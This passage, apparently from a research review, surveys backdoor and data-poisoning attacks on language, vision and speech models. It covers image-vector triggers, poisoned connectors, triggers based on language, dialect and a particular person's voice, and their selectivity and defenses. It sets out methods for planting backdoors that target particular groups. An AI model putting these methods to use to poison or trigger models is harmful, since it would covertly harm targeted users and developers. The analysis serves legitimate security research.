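| InternVL-3 (14B) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
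| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 0 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

With the made-up word as the trigger, three of these models behaved as the hypothesis predicts. In Gemma 3 (4B), a single copy of the trigger among the picture's vectors produced the insult every time.

The two-word phrase mostly failed. In 12 of the 13 models, its vectors produced the insult on at most 12.5% of photographs. The phrase came at the start of every poisoned prompt in training, while the made-up word appeared in random places, so these backdoors probably depended on the phrase's position as well as its words. When the payload was a refusal, however, the same phrase raised the refusal rate in Qwen2-VL (2B) from 0% to 100%.

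Without any trigger, InternVL-3 (14B) insulted the user on every photograph but on only 2% of text-only questions. When the trigger was the made-up word, the false-trigger rate on photographs was 74% or more in 7 of the 13 models. A backdoor learned from text can thus become far less selective when the input includes a picture, and a tester who tried a few photographs would notice. The summary scores exclude 26 of the 208 backdoored models, including those that always misfired.

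The headline improvement of up to 330% over the text trigger appears to come from a version of Gemma 3 (4B) in which the typed trigger worked on only 18.5% of photographs, while several copies of its vectors in the image worked on 80%. Most text triggers in the study already worked close to 100% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

In addition to the 13 models, Wang, Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3.2, which feeds picture vectors to the language model through separate cross-attention layers instead of adding them to the text sequence. Replacing those vectors never activated the backdoor, whatever share was replaced. The researchers suggest this design as a defense, but they tested only one such model and note that an attacker might target the cross-attention layers directly.

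### Testing it with real pictures

The researchers then altered the pixels of 100 photographs for each of eight backdoored models. They compared their method with direct optimization, which starts from the desired output and works back through the whole model to the pixels. Their method optimizes only for a match with the trigger's vectors, so each step uses the encoder and connector but not the much larger language model. The table shows how many of the 100 photographs each method succeeded on, counting timeouts as failures.

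| Model | Payload | Matching the trigger's vectors | Direct optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | Insult | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | Refusal | 4 | 0 |
| InternVL-3 (1B) | Insult | 48 | 71 |
| InternVL-3 (2B) | Refusal | 83 | 24 |
| InternVL-3 (8B) | Refusal | 4 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral (7B) | Insult | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (7B) | Insult | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (13B) | Refusal | 100 | 100 |

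Matching the vectors worked at least once on five models, and direct optimization on three. Over all 800 attempts, matching succeeded 30% of the time and direct optimization 24%. Matching has a clearer advantage in how little computation it needs. On the largest LLaVA model, each step took about 1/22 as much computation as a step of direct optimization. On InternVL-3 (1B), where the encoder makes up much of the model, matching saved only 30% and found fewer pictures.

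Gemma 3 (4B) and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral produced the insult every time the researchers inserted the made-up word's vectors by hand. With the same trigger and payload, neither search found a photograph that worked on either model. The backdoor responds to the right vectors, so the attack fails because the searches cannot find a picture that produces them.

Even the successes do not prove that the backdoor was necessary, because the researchers ran both searches only on backdoored models, and altered pictures can also control a clean model. In *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024) reversed the roles of text and image. They added a border of noise to pictures so that LLaVA-1.5 gave a fixed threatening sentence when the question contained a trigger word, but still answered other questions. This worked 87% to 92% of the time on one set of questions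 about pictures. The attack did not change the model, so it was an adversarial input that imitated a backdoor. Researchers have to run the same search on a clean model to isolate what a planted backdoor adds.

### A poisoned connector

Another attack, which hides the backdoor in the connector, allows that comparison. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, imagine an attacker who publishes a connector for a particular public encoder and language model. A developer combines it with clean copies of both and leaves them unchanged. The attacker has copies of all the parts but can access the finished system only as an ordinary user.

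The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker trains the connector on one example and many altered copies of it, all in one modality, with the payload as the answer. The copies produce similar vectors, so a small region of the shared space becomes tied to the payload. The loss also includes terms that keep the connector's parameters, and its output for clean inputs, close to those of a clean connector.
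2. The attacker averages the vectors of the poisoned examples to find the center of the region.
3. The attacker takes an unrelated input, in any modality that the system accepts, and alters it until the connector maps it close to that center. The attacker then submits it with the prompt used in training.

The third stage does not depend on the modality of the poisoned examples. For instance, an attacker who poisoned the connector with sound can trigger the backdoor with a picture if the finished service does not accept sound. Before alteration, inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.19 to 0.54 with the center, depending on the pair of modalities. Afterward, the average was at least 0.95 for every pair.

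Wang, Bai and colleagues tested PandaGPT and NExT-GPT, which accept several modalities, and ChatBridge, whose connector has a different design. The payload was a harmless fixed sentence. The table gives the percentage of inputs that produced the complete sentence when altered by the largest amount tested.

| System | Poisoned with | Activated by image | Activated by sound | Activated by text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
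| PandaGPT | Image | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| PandaGPT | Sound | 74.5 | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| PandaGPT | Text | 92.5 | 95.0 | 99.7 |
| NExT-GPT | Image | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| NExT-GPT | Sound | 96.0 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| NExT-GPT | Text | 99.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| ChatBridge | Image | 100.0 | 61.0 | not applicable |
| ChatBridge | Sound | 89.0 | 100.0 | not applicable |

Only the results in the image column involve inputs an attacker could upload. In that column, activation across modalities succeeded 74.5% to 99.0% of the time. For text, the researchers changed the encoder's output vectors, and there may be no actual sentence that produces the altered vectors. For sound, they changed features computed from a recording rather than the recording itself.

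These rates also depend on how much the picture may change. The largest alteration let each pixel move by about an eighth of the brightness range. At a quarter of that limit, pictures activated PandaGPT's image-poisoned connector 92.5% of the time, but its text-poisoned connector only 14.5% and its sound-poisoned connector only 1.5%. A picture therefore needs a more visible change to trigger a backdoor planted through text or sound than one planted through images.

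The comparison with a clean connector weakens the case further. Direct optimization against an unpoisoned PandaGPT produced the same sentence with 81.5% of images, 98.5% of sounds and 99.2% of texts. With the image-poisoned connector, the rates were 99.5%, 99.2% and 99.4%, so the backdoor added 18 points for images and less than one point for sound and text. Because the language model is clean, the vectors that make it produce the sentence must exist before any poisoning, and the poisoned connector only makes them easier to reach.

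The backdoor was well hidden, since on unaltered inputs the poisoned connectors never produced the sentence and their captions scored about as well as before. Fine-tuning the image-poisoned connector on clean data for 20 passes left the backdoor's success rate at 81.0% for images and above 99% for sound and text. Removing 40% of the connector's units reduced the rates to between 4% and 25%, but also lowered a caption-quality score from 0.185 to 0.165. Wang, Bai and colleagues consider this a clear drawback, but a developer with reason to suspect that a connector was poisoned might well accept it.

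Compressing the altered pictures as JPEG files stopped the attack completely, but when the researchers accounted for the compression in their search, the success rate returned to between 82.5% and 93.0%.

### Which part of a speech model carries the backdoor

Wang, Bai and colleagues assume that the developer leaves the encoder and language model as they are. Many developers train some parts further, and this can erase a backdoor in another part. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a speech model with an encoder, a connector and a small language model. The model transcribes a recording and estimates the speaker's emotion, gender and age.

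The researchers began with a method familiar from image classifiers, adding a typewriter click to some training recordings and changing the labels. The method needed little adaptation for sound, and with their main encoder its success rate was between 93.7% and 99.2% on all four tasks. For transcription, they had to repeat the click throughout the recording because a single click affected only the nearby part of the transcript.

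They then varied which parts learned from poisoned data. The payload was either a fixed sentence in place of the transcript or the label "angry" in place of the speaker's emotion. These are the success rates, in percent:

| Setup | Transcript | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts trained on poisoned data | 99.2 | 93.7 |
| Only the encoder trained on poisoned data | 95.9 | 90.1 |
| Only the connector trained on poisoned data | 59.0 | 85.3 |
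| Only the language model trained on poisoned data | 0.0 | 57.1 |
| Poisoned encoder reused, other parts trained on clean data | 0.0 | 63.5 |
| Poisoned connector reused, other parts trained on clean data | 0.0 | 19.1 |
| Poisoned language model reused, other parts trained on clean data | 0.0 | 17.2 |

The encoder could carry either backdoor almost by itself, but the backdoors also worked when the encoder was clean. When the researchers kept one of the three parts clean and trained the other two on poisoned data, the attack still succeeded at least 84% of the time, whichever part was clean. Checking only one part therefore gives a developer little protection if the attacker has poisoned the data for the other two.

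Backdoors usually failed when a poisoned part was reused in a clean system. The exception was the emotion backdoor in the encoder, which still worked 63.5% of the time. The rates of 17% and 19% for the other two parts are harder to interpret. These models also mislabeled between 31% and 47% of clean recordings, so some of the "angry" labels may be ordinary mistakes.

To find out where the backdoor disappeared, Fortier and colleagues compared the vectors for the same recording with and without the click. When the encoder was poisoned for transcription, its two output vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.62, but they were almost identical after passing through a connector trained on clean data. When the encoder was poisoned for emotion, the similarity after the connector was 0.93, so part of the click's effect survived.

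According to the researchers, clean training restores the right answer because the fixed sentence conflicts sharply with what the speaker said. Emotion is more ambiguous, so "angry" can remain plausible for a recording labeled as fear. The gender and age backdoors, which also contradict fairly definite facts, disappeared as well. A simpler cause may also contribute. Clean speech contains no clicks, so clean training does nothing to make the connector preserve whatever marks them.

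An attacker who expects users to retrain a model can design a backdoor to survive it. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes a backdoor for models that control robots, planted only in the parts of the model that fine-tuning hardly changes. After users fine-tuned the model on clean data, the backdoor still worked 95.3% of the time in one simulated environment and 79.8% of the time on real robot tasks, compared with 31.7% and 36.6% for an earlier attack. Fortier and colleagues used a simple attack that was not designed to survive retraining, so other backdoors could carry over from a downloaded component where theirs failed.

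### How the three senses compare

The evidence is strongest for attacks that reuse a poisoning method from one modality in another. Ordinary poisoning worked on speech about as often as on text and images, and the attacker didn't need the finished model's parameters. These attacks also have the most familiar defense, because a developer can inspect the training data for each modality separately.

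Triggering a backdoor through a different kind of input from the one used to plant it is less reliable than using the original trigger. It is also harder, because the attacker needs the model's parameters, or copies of its parts, as well as knowledge of the backdoor. However, the common precaution of filtering a known trigger word out of users' questions doesn't stop a picture that produces the same vectors as the word. Removing the backdoor from the model prevents both triggers from working, although the attacker can still try an adversarial picture that doesn't rely on a backdoor.

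Whether a system inherits a backdoor from a downloaded part depends mostly on what the developer does after downloading it. Wang, Bai and colleagues' connector kept its backdoor because everything around it stayed frozen, and even fine-tuning the connector itself on clean data did not remove it. In the speech model, training the surrounding parts on clean data was usually enough to remove the backdoor. The two experiments differ in modality, payload and trigger, so they do not establish which kind of retraining is safest, but they do show that a backdoor can survive even when most of the system is clean.

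### What this means for targeting a group

An altered picture has the same effect whoever submits it, so the backdoor activates at the same rate for members of a group and for everyone else (*s* equals *f* in the formula for selectivity). The group's share of the people affected therefore equals its share of the people who submit the picture. If 80% of submitters belong to the group, about 80% of the people affected will too.

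An attacker can therefore target a group only by controlling who receives the picture. They might put it on a community's website, or send it to particular people and hope that they ask an assistant about it. This resembles ordinary phishing, and it lacks the main advantage of a group-linked trigger, which is that the attacker doesn't have to deliver anything. It also leaves a file that investigators can find and test. A fairness audit could still miss the backdoor, as with any added trigger.

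Inherited backdoors are more relevant to group targeting because they don't have to respond to an artificial trigger. When Fortier and colleagues divided the vectors of poisoned and clean recordings into two clusters, the clusters for three of the four attacks reflected the speaker's gender instead of the presence of the click. A backdoor in a downloaded encoder could respond directly to a feature such as gender, much as Krčo and colleagues' backdoor responds to a voice.

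An attacker could also combine an altered picture with something the user supplies. For example, a backdoor might require both a vector that the altered picture can produce and a question in a particular language, so that a picture on a public page would harm only the people who asked about it in that language. None of these experiments tried this. The false triggers in *Under the Skin* suggest that it would be hard to do with a backdoor trained on text alone, because if ordinary photographs can also meet the picture condition, only the language determines who is harmed.

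## The user's language as the trigger

The language a user writes in can trigger a backdoor, without any added word or picture. Huang and colleagues had suggested using a language as one of two parts of a trigger, and in *BadLingual* Wang and colleagues made it the whole trigger. Wang and colleagues tested only text models. They assume an attacker who trains a model and then releases it or runs it as an online service.

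The attack was tested with two payloads. One makes the model tell users, in their own language, that its speakers have lower intelligence, and the other makes the model answer "A" to every multiple-choice question.

### The basic attack

To plant the backdoor, the attacker machine-translates a random 5% of an English training set into the target group's language and replaces the answers with the payload. The other 95% stays in English with the correct answers, so the model can learn to distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones by their language.

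Across two models and seven languages, the attack succeeded between 96.2% and 99.9% of the time on two simple tasks, judging whether a film review is favorable and sorting news stories by topic. Accuracy in English stayed within about one percentage point of a model trained on clean data.

For models that write out their answers, Wang and colleagues report over 90% success in most cases across 15 languages. Their detailed results cover 72 combinations of three languages (German, French and Italian), four models, three sets of multiple-choice questions and two payloads. Of these, 46 exceeded 90%. Most of the others involved ARC-e, a set of school science questions, where only 6 of 24 combinations exceeded 90%. On one model, GLM-4-9B, the rates for ARC-e ranged from 26% to 63%. The lower rates may be because ARC-e is the smallest of the three datasets, so poisoning 5% of it produces the fewest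 poisoned examples. Some successes with the "A" payload also occur by chance, since a clean model would choose A on about a quarter of four-option questions.

The researchers tried the other twelve languages only on Llama-3.1-8B. Most reached about 90%, including Chinese at 91.3%, but Mongolian and Thai did worse. The model may be weaker in these two languages. Wang and colleagues suspect instead that it replaces many Mongolian and Thai words with a marker for unknown text because its vocabulary lacks them. That is doubtful, because Llama 3.1 splits unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, down to single bytes if necessary.

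### From one task to any task

The success of a backdoor planted this way depends on the task as well as the language. Wang and colleagues trained a chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on poisoned data from CommonsenseQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and then tested the backdoor on five other tasks. The table shows the success rates in percent.

| Task | French | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
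| CommonsenseQA (used in training) | 96.61 | 97.82 | 97.83 |
| ARC-e (school science) | 74.09 | 69.62 | 72.11 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 62.97 | 49.68 | 41.64 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 13.27 | 16.96 | 8.01 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 8.37 | 6.44 | 6.61 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 5.81 | 4.59 | 3.75 |

Someone who asked in French about everyday physics would therefore rarely see the payload. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to small differences in sentence style between tasks. In effect, the backdoor depended on the style of the training questions as well as the user's language, which the attacker had not intended.

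Their remedy borrows from adversarial training, which developers normally use to make a model resist manipulated inputs. The attacker first plants the backdoor with everyday sentences in the trigger language instead of questions from one task. The attacker then searches for short openings that make the backdoored model answer normally when placed before such sentences, adds these cases to the training data with the payload as the answer, and retrains the model. Because the wording varies more while the language stays the same, the model relies more on the language. The search favors openings that read as fluent text in the trigger language, since gibberish could weaken the link between the language and the payload.

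The next table compares this method with a baseline that uses the same everyday sentences but no openings from the search. Each entry gives the baseline's average percentage success rate over the six tasks, then the rate with adversarial training. The payload is always the insult. Wang and colleagues left out the "A" payload because an attacker who doesn't know the task can't know how its answers should look.

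| Chat model | German | Italian | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4 → 55.8 | 29.1 → 23.0 | 40.5 → 77.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 57.0 → 67.8 | 43.2 → 54.2 | 66.8 → 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.0 → 16.0 | 13.8 → 38.4 | 16.7 → 24.8 |

The baseline's success rate averaged 37.61% over all nine combinations. The average gain was 12 points and the largest was 37.35 points, for French on Llama, but the success rate fell in two combinations. Even for French on Llama, the success rate varied from 57% on PIQA to 93% on CommonsenseQA. Qwen's average over the six tasks never reached 40%, and Wang and colleagues noticed that the model often replied in Chinese, perhaps because Chinese dominated its training. Repeating the search and the training several times improved the results slightly.

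A low rate may be enough when the payload is an insult. If the insult appears on 25% of questions, independently each time, someone who asks five questions has a 76% chance of seeing it at least once. Users can also easily recognize and report an insult, whereas they may never notice a wrong answer.

### German, or anything but English?

Wang and colleagues measured false triggers by counting how often an English question got a reply in another language. The rate was close to 0% in nearly every setting, but their table lists 40.5% for CommonsenseQA on DeepSeek, with German as the trigger and the insult as the payload. They nonetheless describe the rate as extremely low throughout.

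A larger gap is that all the tests of normal behavior were in English. The claim that French and Chinese users of a German-triggered model get normal answers comes from an illustration of the attack, not a measurement. In the basic attack, every clean training example is also in English, so a model could satisfy the training objective equally well by treating either German or any language other than English as the trigger. To rule out the broader trigger, the attacker would need clean examples in other languages, which would serve the same purpose as the negative samples in a two-key attack.

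With adversarial training, the objective has no term for clean data. Wang and colleagues reason that the model still behaves normally in English because English shares few tokens with the trigger language and the poisoned dataset is small. If so, languages that share more tokens with the trigger language are less protected. The experiments don't test close pairs, such as Dutch with a German trigger or Spanish with an Italian one. A model may distinguish these languages well in ordinary use, but that doesn't establish which distinction its backdoor uses.

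### Filtering and translating the input

A filter that removes odd words can do little when every word is part of the trigger. Wang and colleagues tested one such filter, ONION, on a small multilingual classifier. For news stories, it reduced the attack's success rate only from 99.7% to 98.4% when the trigger was German, from 98.9% to 97.8% for French and from 98.0% to 94.2% for Italian. It reduced the success rate of a backdoor triggered by an inserted sentence from 100% to 77.5%.

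The advantage was less consistent on film reviews. The attack success rate with Italian as the trigger fell from 99.1% to 86.7%, below the 93.7% that remained for a conventional inserted trigger. ONION stopped few attacks, and it also lowered accuracy on clean English text by about 3 or 4 points in the models with language backdoors.

Translating every question into English before the model reads it should remove the trigger. Wang and colleagues propose this defense based on the model's normal accuracy in English, but they did not test the translation step. They also advise against using it routinely, because translation loses meaning and prevents the model from using what it knows about a particular language and culture. In *CL-Attack*, Zheng et al. (2025) developed a translation defense against a backdoor triggered by a particular mixture of languages within one text. It only partly worked,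 but their trigger also depends on the text's structure, so translation might work better against a single-language trigger.

### Backdoors that leak into other languages

An attacker who targets one language needs the backdoor to stay inactive in others. The available evidence comes from a somewhat different attack, in which researchers add a trigger word or sentence to training examples in one language and test whether it also works in others. This evidence is most relevant to Huang and colleagues' two-key version, which requires a certain word in a certain language.

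In *TuBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to make a backdoor spread from one language to others. They poisoned 20% of the training examples in one language, or about 1.7% of a twelve-language dataset, and translated the trigger sentence for each test language. On BLOOM, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, the attack's success rate was above 99% in the poisoned language but uneven in the others. Poisoning both Portuguese and Vietnamese raised the average across all twelve languages to 71.3%, with English, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese above 98%. The backdoor spread least to languages that were not in BLOOM's pretraining data, such as German and Thai.

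The same method also worked across languages in OpenAI's GPT-4o. On average, the model refused 99.5% of triggered requests in twelve languages after training on poisoned French data, and 99.7% after training on poisoned Chinese data. The name "Obama" and the topic of sports also worked as triggers across languages, with no inserted sentence. He et al. conclude that the risk grows as models get better at relating one language to another.

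Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*, found much more variation among models of similar size. They trained three models to rate the toxicity of sentences in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Hindi. They added a rare two-letter string to 600, 800 or 1,000 neutral sentences in one language at a time and labeled those sentences toxic. The table gives average success rates in percent. Each row combines six versions of a model, one for each poisoned language.

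| Model | Poisoned share of training data | Success in the poisoned language | Success in the other five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse (8B) | 2.5% | 73.4 | 2.3 |
| Aya Expanse (8B) | 3.3% | 74.8 | 1.2 |
| Aya Expanse (8B) | 4.2% | 74.6 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 2.5% | 22.8 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 3.3% | 55.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 4.2% | 88.0 | 8.6 |
| Gemma (7B) | 2.5% | 96.0 | 57.8 |
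| Gemma (7B) | 3.3% | 97.5 | 66.4 |
| Gemma (7B) | 4.2% | 89.2 | 13.8 |

The backdoor hardly spread in Aya, spread between a few pairs of languages in Llama, and spread widely in Gemma at the two lower poisoning rates. Beniwal and colleagues report a higher average of 71.6% for Gemma at the 3.3% poisoning rate, but they include the poisoned language itself.

At a poisoning rate of 4.2%, most of the backdoor's spread to other languages in Gemma disappeared. Portuguese was the exception, and the average for the other languages would be 2.6% without it. It is unclear why more poisoning would confine the backdoor. The researchers also varied the training settings, so the poisoning rate may not be the only thing that changed between runs.

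The spread also depended on which language was poisoned. At the two lower rates, poisoning Gemma in English produced the payload on more than 92% of triggered Hindi sentences, while poisoning it in Hindi affected at most 2% in any other language. Similarity of script also appears to matter, although Beniwal and colleagues conclude that it has little to do with the spread. When the trigger was in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, poisoning Gemma in English at 3.3% affected only 0.4% of Hindi sentences, compared with 92.6% when the trigger was in Latin letters.

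These differences largely determine whether a two-key attack can single out a group. Suppose that 2% of inputs containing the trigger word are in the target language and the rest are divided evenly among the other five. With 3.3% poisoning in Italian, Gemma produces the payload on 99.4% of triggered Italian inputs and 81.6% of those in the other languages, so only about 2% of affected inputs are Italian. With the same amount of poisoning in Portuguese, Aya's rates are 94.4% and 0.8%, so about 71% of affected inputs are Portuguese.

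With 4.2% poisoning in Spanish, the attack also reduced Aya's accuracy on ordinary Spanish sentences from 79.0% to 56.3%, while the model's accuracy in English rose slightly. A developer who checked each language separately would see the drop even without knowing the trigger.

Backdoors may not spread between languages in smaller models. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a simplified version of *TuBA* on three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and found a cross-lingual success rate of 0% in all 24 tests. However, the backdoor planted in English barely worked even in English, with a success rate of at most 1.0% on one of the models. A backdoor that the model has not learned cannot spread, so half of these tests provide little evidence about the effect of model size.

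### Who writes in a language

Even a backdoor that detected a language perfectly would identify a population only approximately. Wang and colleagues estimate that a Chinese-language backdoor could affect about 1.04 billion people by multiplying the 1.14 billion Chinese speakers by the success rate of 91.34%. This estimate assumes that every speaker uses the compromised model and writes to it in Chinese.

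Suppose that 20,000 members of a community use a service and that 12,000 of them write to it in the community's language. Another 5,000 users who write in that language are learners, translators or other outsiders. A backdoor with a 95% success rate and no false triggers in other languages would hit 11,400 members and 4,750 outsiders. It would miss 43% of the community, and 29% of its victims would be outsiders. Better training could raise the success rate, but the backdoor would still miss the 8,000 members who write in English, because their messages don't contain the trigger.

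The members of the targeted group whom a language trigger misses are mostly bilingual people writing in another language. This may help the attacker, since people who know only the trigger language have the most trouble comparing the model's answers in that language with its answers in English. But a bilingual user who asks the same question in both languages could discover the backdoor by accident.

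Translators and learners also mix languages. They might paste in a German paragraph and ask about it in English, and many bilingual people switch languages within a message. Wang and colleagues tested questions written in one language, so it is unknown how their backdoor responds to mixed input. The attack by Zheng et al., which had a success rate of nearly 100%, shows that a model can learn the mixture itself as a trigger. In principle, an attacker could use such a trigger to target people who mix two languages in a characteristic way.

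Many languages are spoken by several populations. A German trigger cannot separate Austrians from Germans, and a Portuguese trigger would reach far more Brazilians than people in Portugal. A trigger language matches a specific group most closely when it has one concentrated community of speakers and few learners. Models are often less proficient in such languages, and the weak results for Mongolian and Thai suggest that this can hinder the attack. But He and colleagues point out that developers design data filters mainly for widely used languages, so poisoned examples in smaller ones are more likely to get through.

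### Dialect as a trigger

A dialect could identify a narrower group than a language does, and its speakers may use it without thinking of it as a choice. But dialect and group still don't match exactly. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), a study of African-American English on Twitter, notes that many African Americans do not speak it and that some of its speakers are not African American.

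The most direct evidence comes from *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), which treats African American Vernacular English (AAVE) as a hidden trigger. A small amount of poisoned data raised the toxicity of the model's replies most for prompts in AAVE. The poisoning also affected replies to Standard American English, though these were less toxic. The separation between the dialects was much weaker than the near-total separation Wang and colleagues found between English and other languages.

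A difference in degree between a model's responses to two dialects is hard to attribute to a backdoor, because clean models also treat dialects differently. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), earlier research found that models expressed negative judgments of African Americans when only the dialect indicated race, but positive ones when the prompt named the group. A test for a dialect backdoor therefore has to compare the poisoned model with a clean one on the same prompts, or the original gap between dialects would look like part of the attack.

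The same work reports that African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. This scarcity could make a backdoor easier to plant. Zhang and colleagues found that clean examples containing a trigger word weaken the backdoor, and a rare dialect would have few such examples. No one appears to have tested this for dialects.

*Do LLMs condition safety behaviour on dialect*, a preliminary study on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to train a model to misbehave for only one of two dialects, using pairs of prompts that differ only in dialect. The pairs help to separate the effect of dialect from that of subject matter, which would be mixed together in a collection of real messages.

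Related attacks suggest that a model can learn to treat a way of writing, instead of a fixed phrase, as the trigger. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) uses styles such as informal, legal and Shakespearean English. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) aimed a backdoor at people who make violent requests in angry language. Their trigger sentences varied in six respects, including dialect (standard English or AAVE).

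With 10% of the training data poisoned, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 85.6% of violent requests that came with angry sentences it had not seen in training, but also to 28.1% of normal inputs. Dutta and colleagues did not measure the effect of dialect by itself, so the anger in every trigger sentence may account for the result.

### Models that take images or speech

Only one published experiment appears to have used language as a trigger in a model that takes images or speech: an attack on a driving model with a cross-lingual text trigger. None of the twelve attacks in *BackdoorVLM* uses language as a trigger. Krčo and colleagues list earlier audio triggers, including birdsong, footsteps, background noise, speaking speed, room acoustics and a voice altered by software, but no language or accent.

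The attack would probably work on a model that takes images, because a typed question reaches the language model in much the same way with or without a picture. But with images, it is less clear what counts as the user's language. If someone photographs a German menu and asks about it in English, it is unknown whether the German text would activate a backdoor trained on German questions.

An attacker could also use speech to target people who avoid a text trigger by switching to English, since many of them speak English with an accent. A model that processes audio directly might learn to respond to that accent. If a product transcribes speech first, the transcript preserves the language but mostly loses the accent, so the attacker would have to put an accent backdoor in the transcription model.

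## A person's voice as the trigger

A backdoor in a speech model can target one person. In the attack by Krčo and colleagues, a transcription model writes "I am hacked" whenever the actor Judi Dench speaks, and transcribes other people normally. A person's voice stays the same across conversations, even if they switch languages. The trigger doesn't depend on the words spoken, so a correct transcript would not reveal it.

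The attacker has to be able to fine-tune the model before people use it. The attacker could be a dishonest provider or an insider at an honest one.

### Earlier audio triggers

Most earlier attacks on speech models required adding a sound to each recording or altering the recording with software. *Can You Hear It?* used an inaudible ultrasonic signal and had a 100% success rate with less than 1% of the data poisoned.

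A filter that keeps only speech can remove many added sounds. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, trained three audio language models to comply with harmful requests when a recording contained background noise. The filter cut the attack's average success rate from 88.7% to 1.3%. It was much less effective against triggers that were part of the speech itself, where success rates fell from 100% to 83.3% for a changed speaking speed and to 76.3% for an emotional tone.

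Earlier attacks had also used voices as triggers, but only artificial ones. The attacks in *VSVC* (2022) and *Fake the Real* (2023) use voice-conversion software to make training recordings sound like a chosen speaker. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker has to convert a new recording in the same way. *EmoBack* (2024) applies the idea to emotional tone. *Pmeta-TLA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) converts only part of each utterance, because a defender could use a speaker-verification model to spot a fully converted voice. Most of these attacks target small models that recognize a fixed list of commands or speakers.

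In an earlier paper, *Devil in the Room*, Chen, Xu and colleagues used a room's acoustics as the trigger, with no added sound. The attack had success rates above 92% against command recognition and 97% against speaker recognition. Because the trigger is tied to a place, it could affect anyone who speaks there.

### Training in two phases

A transcription model should write the same words whoever says them, so its training gives it little reason to keep track of voices. Krčo and colleagues therefore train the model in two phases:

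1. The model continues to transcribe recordings of many people but also has to identify who is speaking. This makes it represent different voices more distinctly. The recordings contain no payload.
2. The model trains on recordings of the target with the payload as the answer, mixed with recordings of other people and their correct transcripts. The other voices have the same function as negative samples in a two-key attack.

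The second phase alone is enough to plant a fixed phrase. With the same total training, the success rate on Whisper-medium was 84.9% with the second phase alone and 83.5% with both. But the model trained only in the second phase made more transcription errors and produced the payload on 2.5% of other people's clips, while the two-phase model produced it on none.

That difference in false triggers is weak evidence. If each of the three runs used 80 clips, as elsewhere in the study, 2.5% is six false triggers. The two-phase models in the main experiment had four.

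The models' internal vectors are better evidence that the first phase matters. A simple classifier could distinguish the target from other speakers with about 98% accuracy in both models, so both sets of vectors contained that information. After both phases, it dominated the main direction in which the encoder's vectors varied, but after the second phase alone, it contributed almost nothing to that direction.

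Krčo and colleagues then copied one late encoder layer from the two-phase model into the one-phase model. After this change, the payload appeared on 12 of 16 recordings that had not previously activated the one-phase model's backdoor. They conclude that the one-phase model had learned a different and less selective rule. It may have relied on any feature of the target's recordings that happened to predict the payload.

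### Results for different models and voices

The main experiment used two minutes of Dench's real speech and 18 minutes of cloned speech. The recordings came from VoxCeleb2, a collection of celebrity clips. The researchers tested the backdoor on 190 real clips from 20 other recording sessions, so the model could not succeed by recognizing a familiar microphone or room.

The table gives each model's average in percent over three training runs with different random seeds, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. FLEURS is a benchmark of people reading sentences aloud. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken.

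| Model | Success on Dench | False triggers on VoxCeleb2 | False triggers on FLEURS | Word error rate on FLEURS, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2 ± 14.3 | 1.7 ± 2.9 | 0.0 | 6.7 → 13.2 |
| Parakeet | 97.0 ± 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.2 → 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4 ± 13.7 | 3.8 ± 1.3 | 26.1 ± 25.4 | 5.9 → 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4 ± 5.4 | 3.8 ± 1.3 | 19.5 ± 5.1 | 9.9 → 26.3 |

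Whisper and Parakeet only transcribe speech, while the Qwen models are audio language models that can also answer questions about it. Parakeet gave the most consistent results. Whisper-medium's success rate had a standard deviation of 14.3 points across three runs, which implies that the weakest run had a success rate of about 74%.

Two minutes of real speech were enough mainly because the attack also used cloned speech. Without the cloned speech, the attack's success rate on Whisper-medium was 72.6%. Using four or six minutes of real speech instead of two, within the same 20-minute total, raised the success rate by only about one point. A short public interview could therefore provide enough material.

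Dench was the most favorable target, however. For four other actors, the success rate on Whisper-medium ranged from 49.9% to 67.7%. A wider comparison averaged the results for those four:

| Model | Average success for four other actors (%) |
|---|---|
| Whisper-large | 86.8 |
| Parakeet | 61.9 |
| Whisper-medium | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 32.0 |
| Whisper-small | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 20.5 |
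| Voxtral Mini 3B | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 18.0 |

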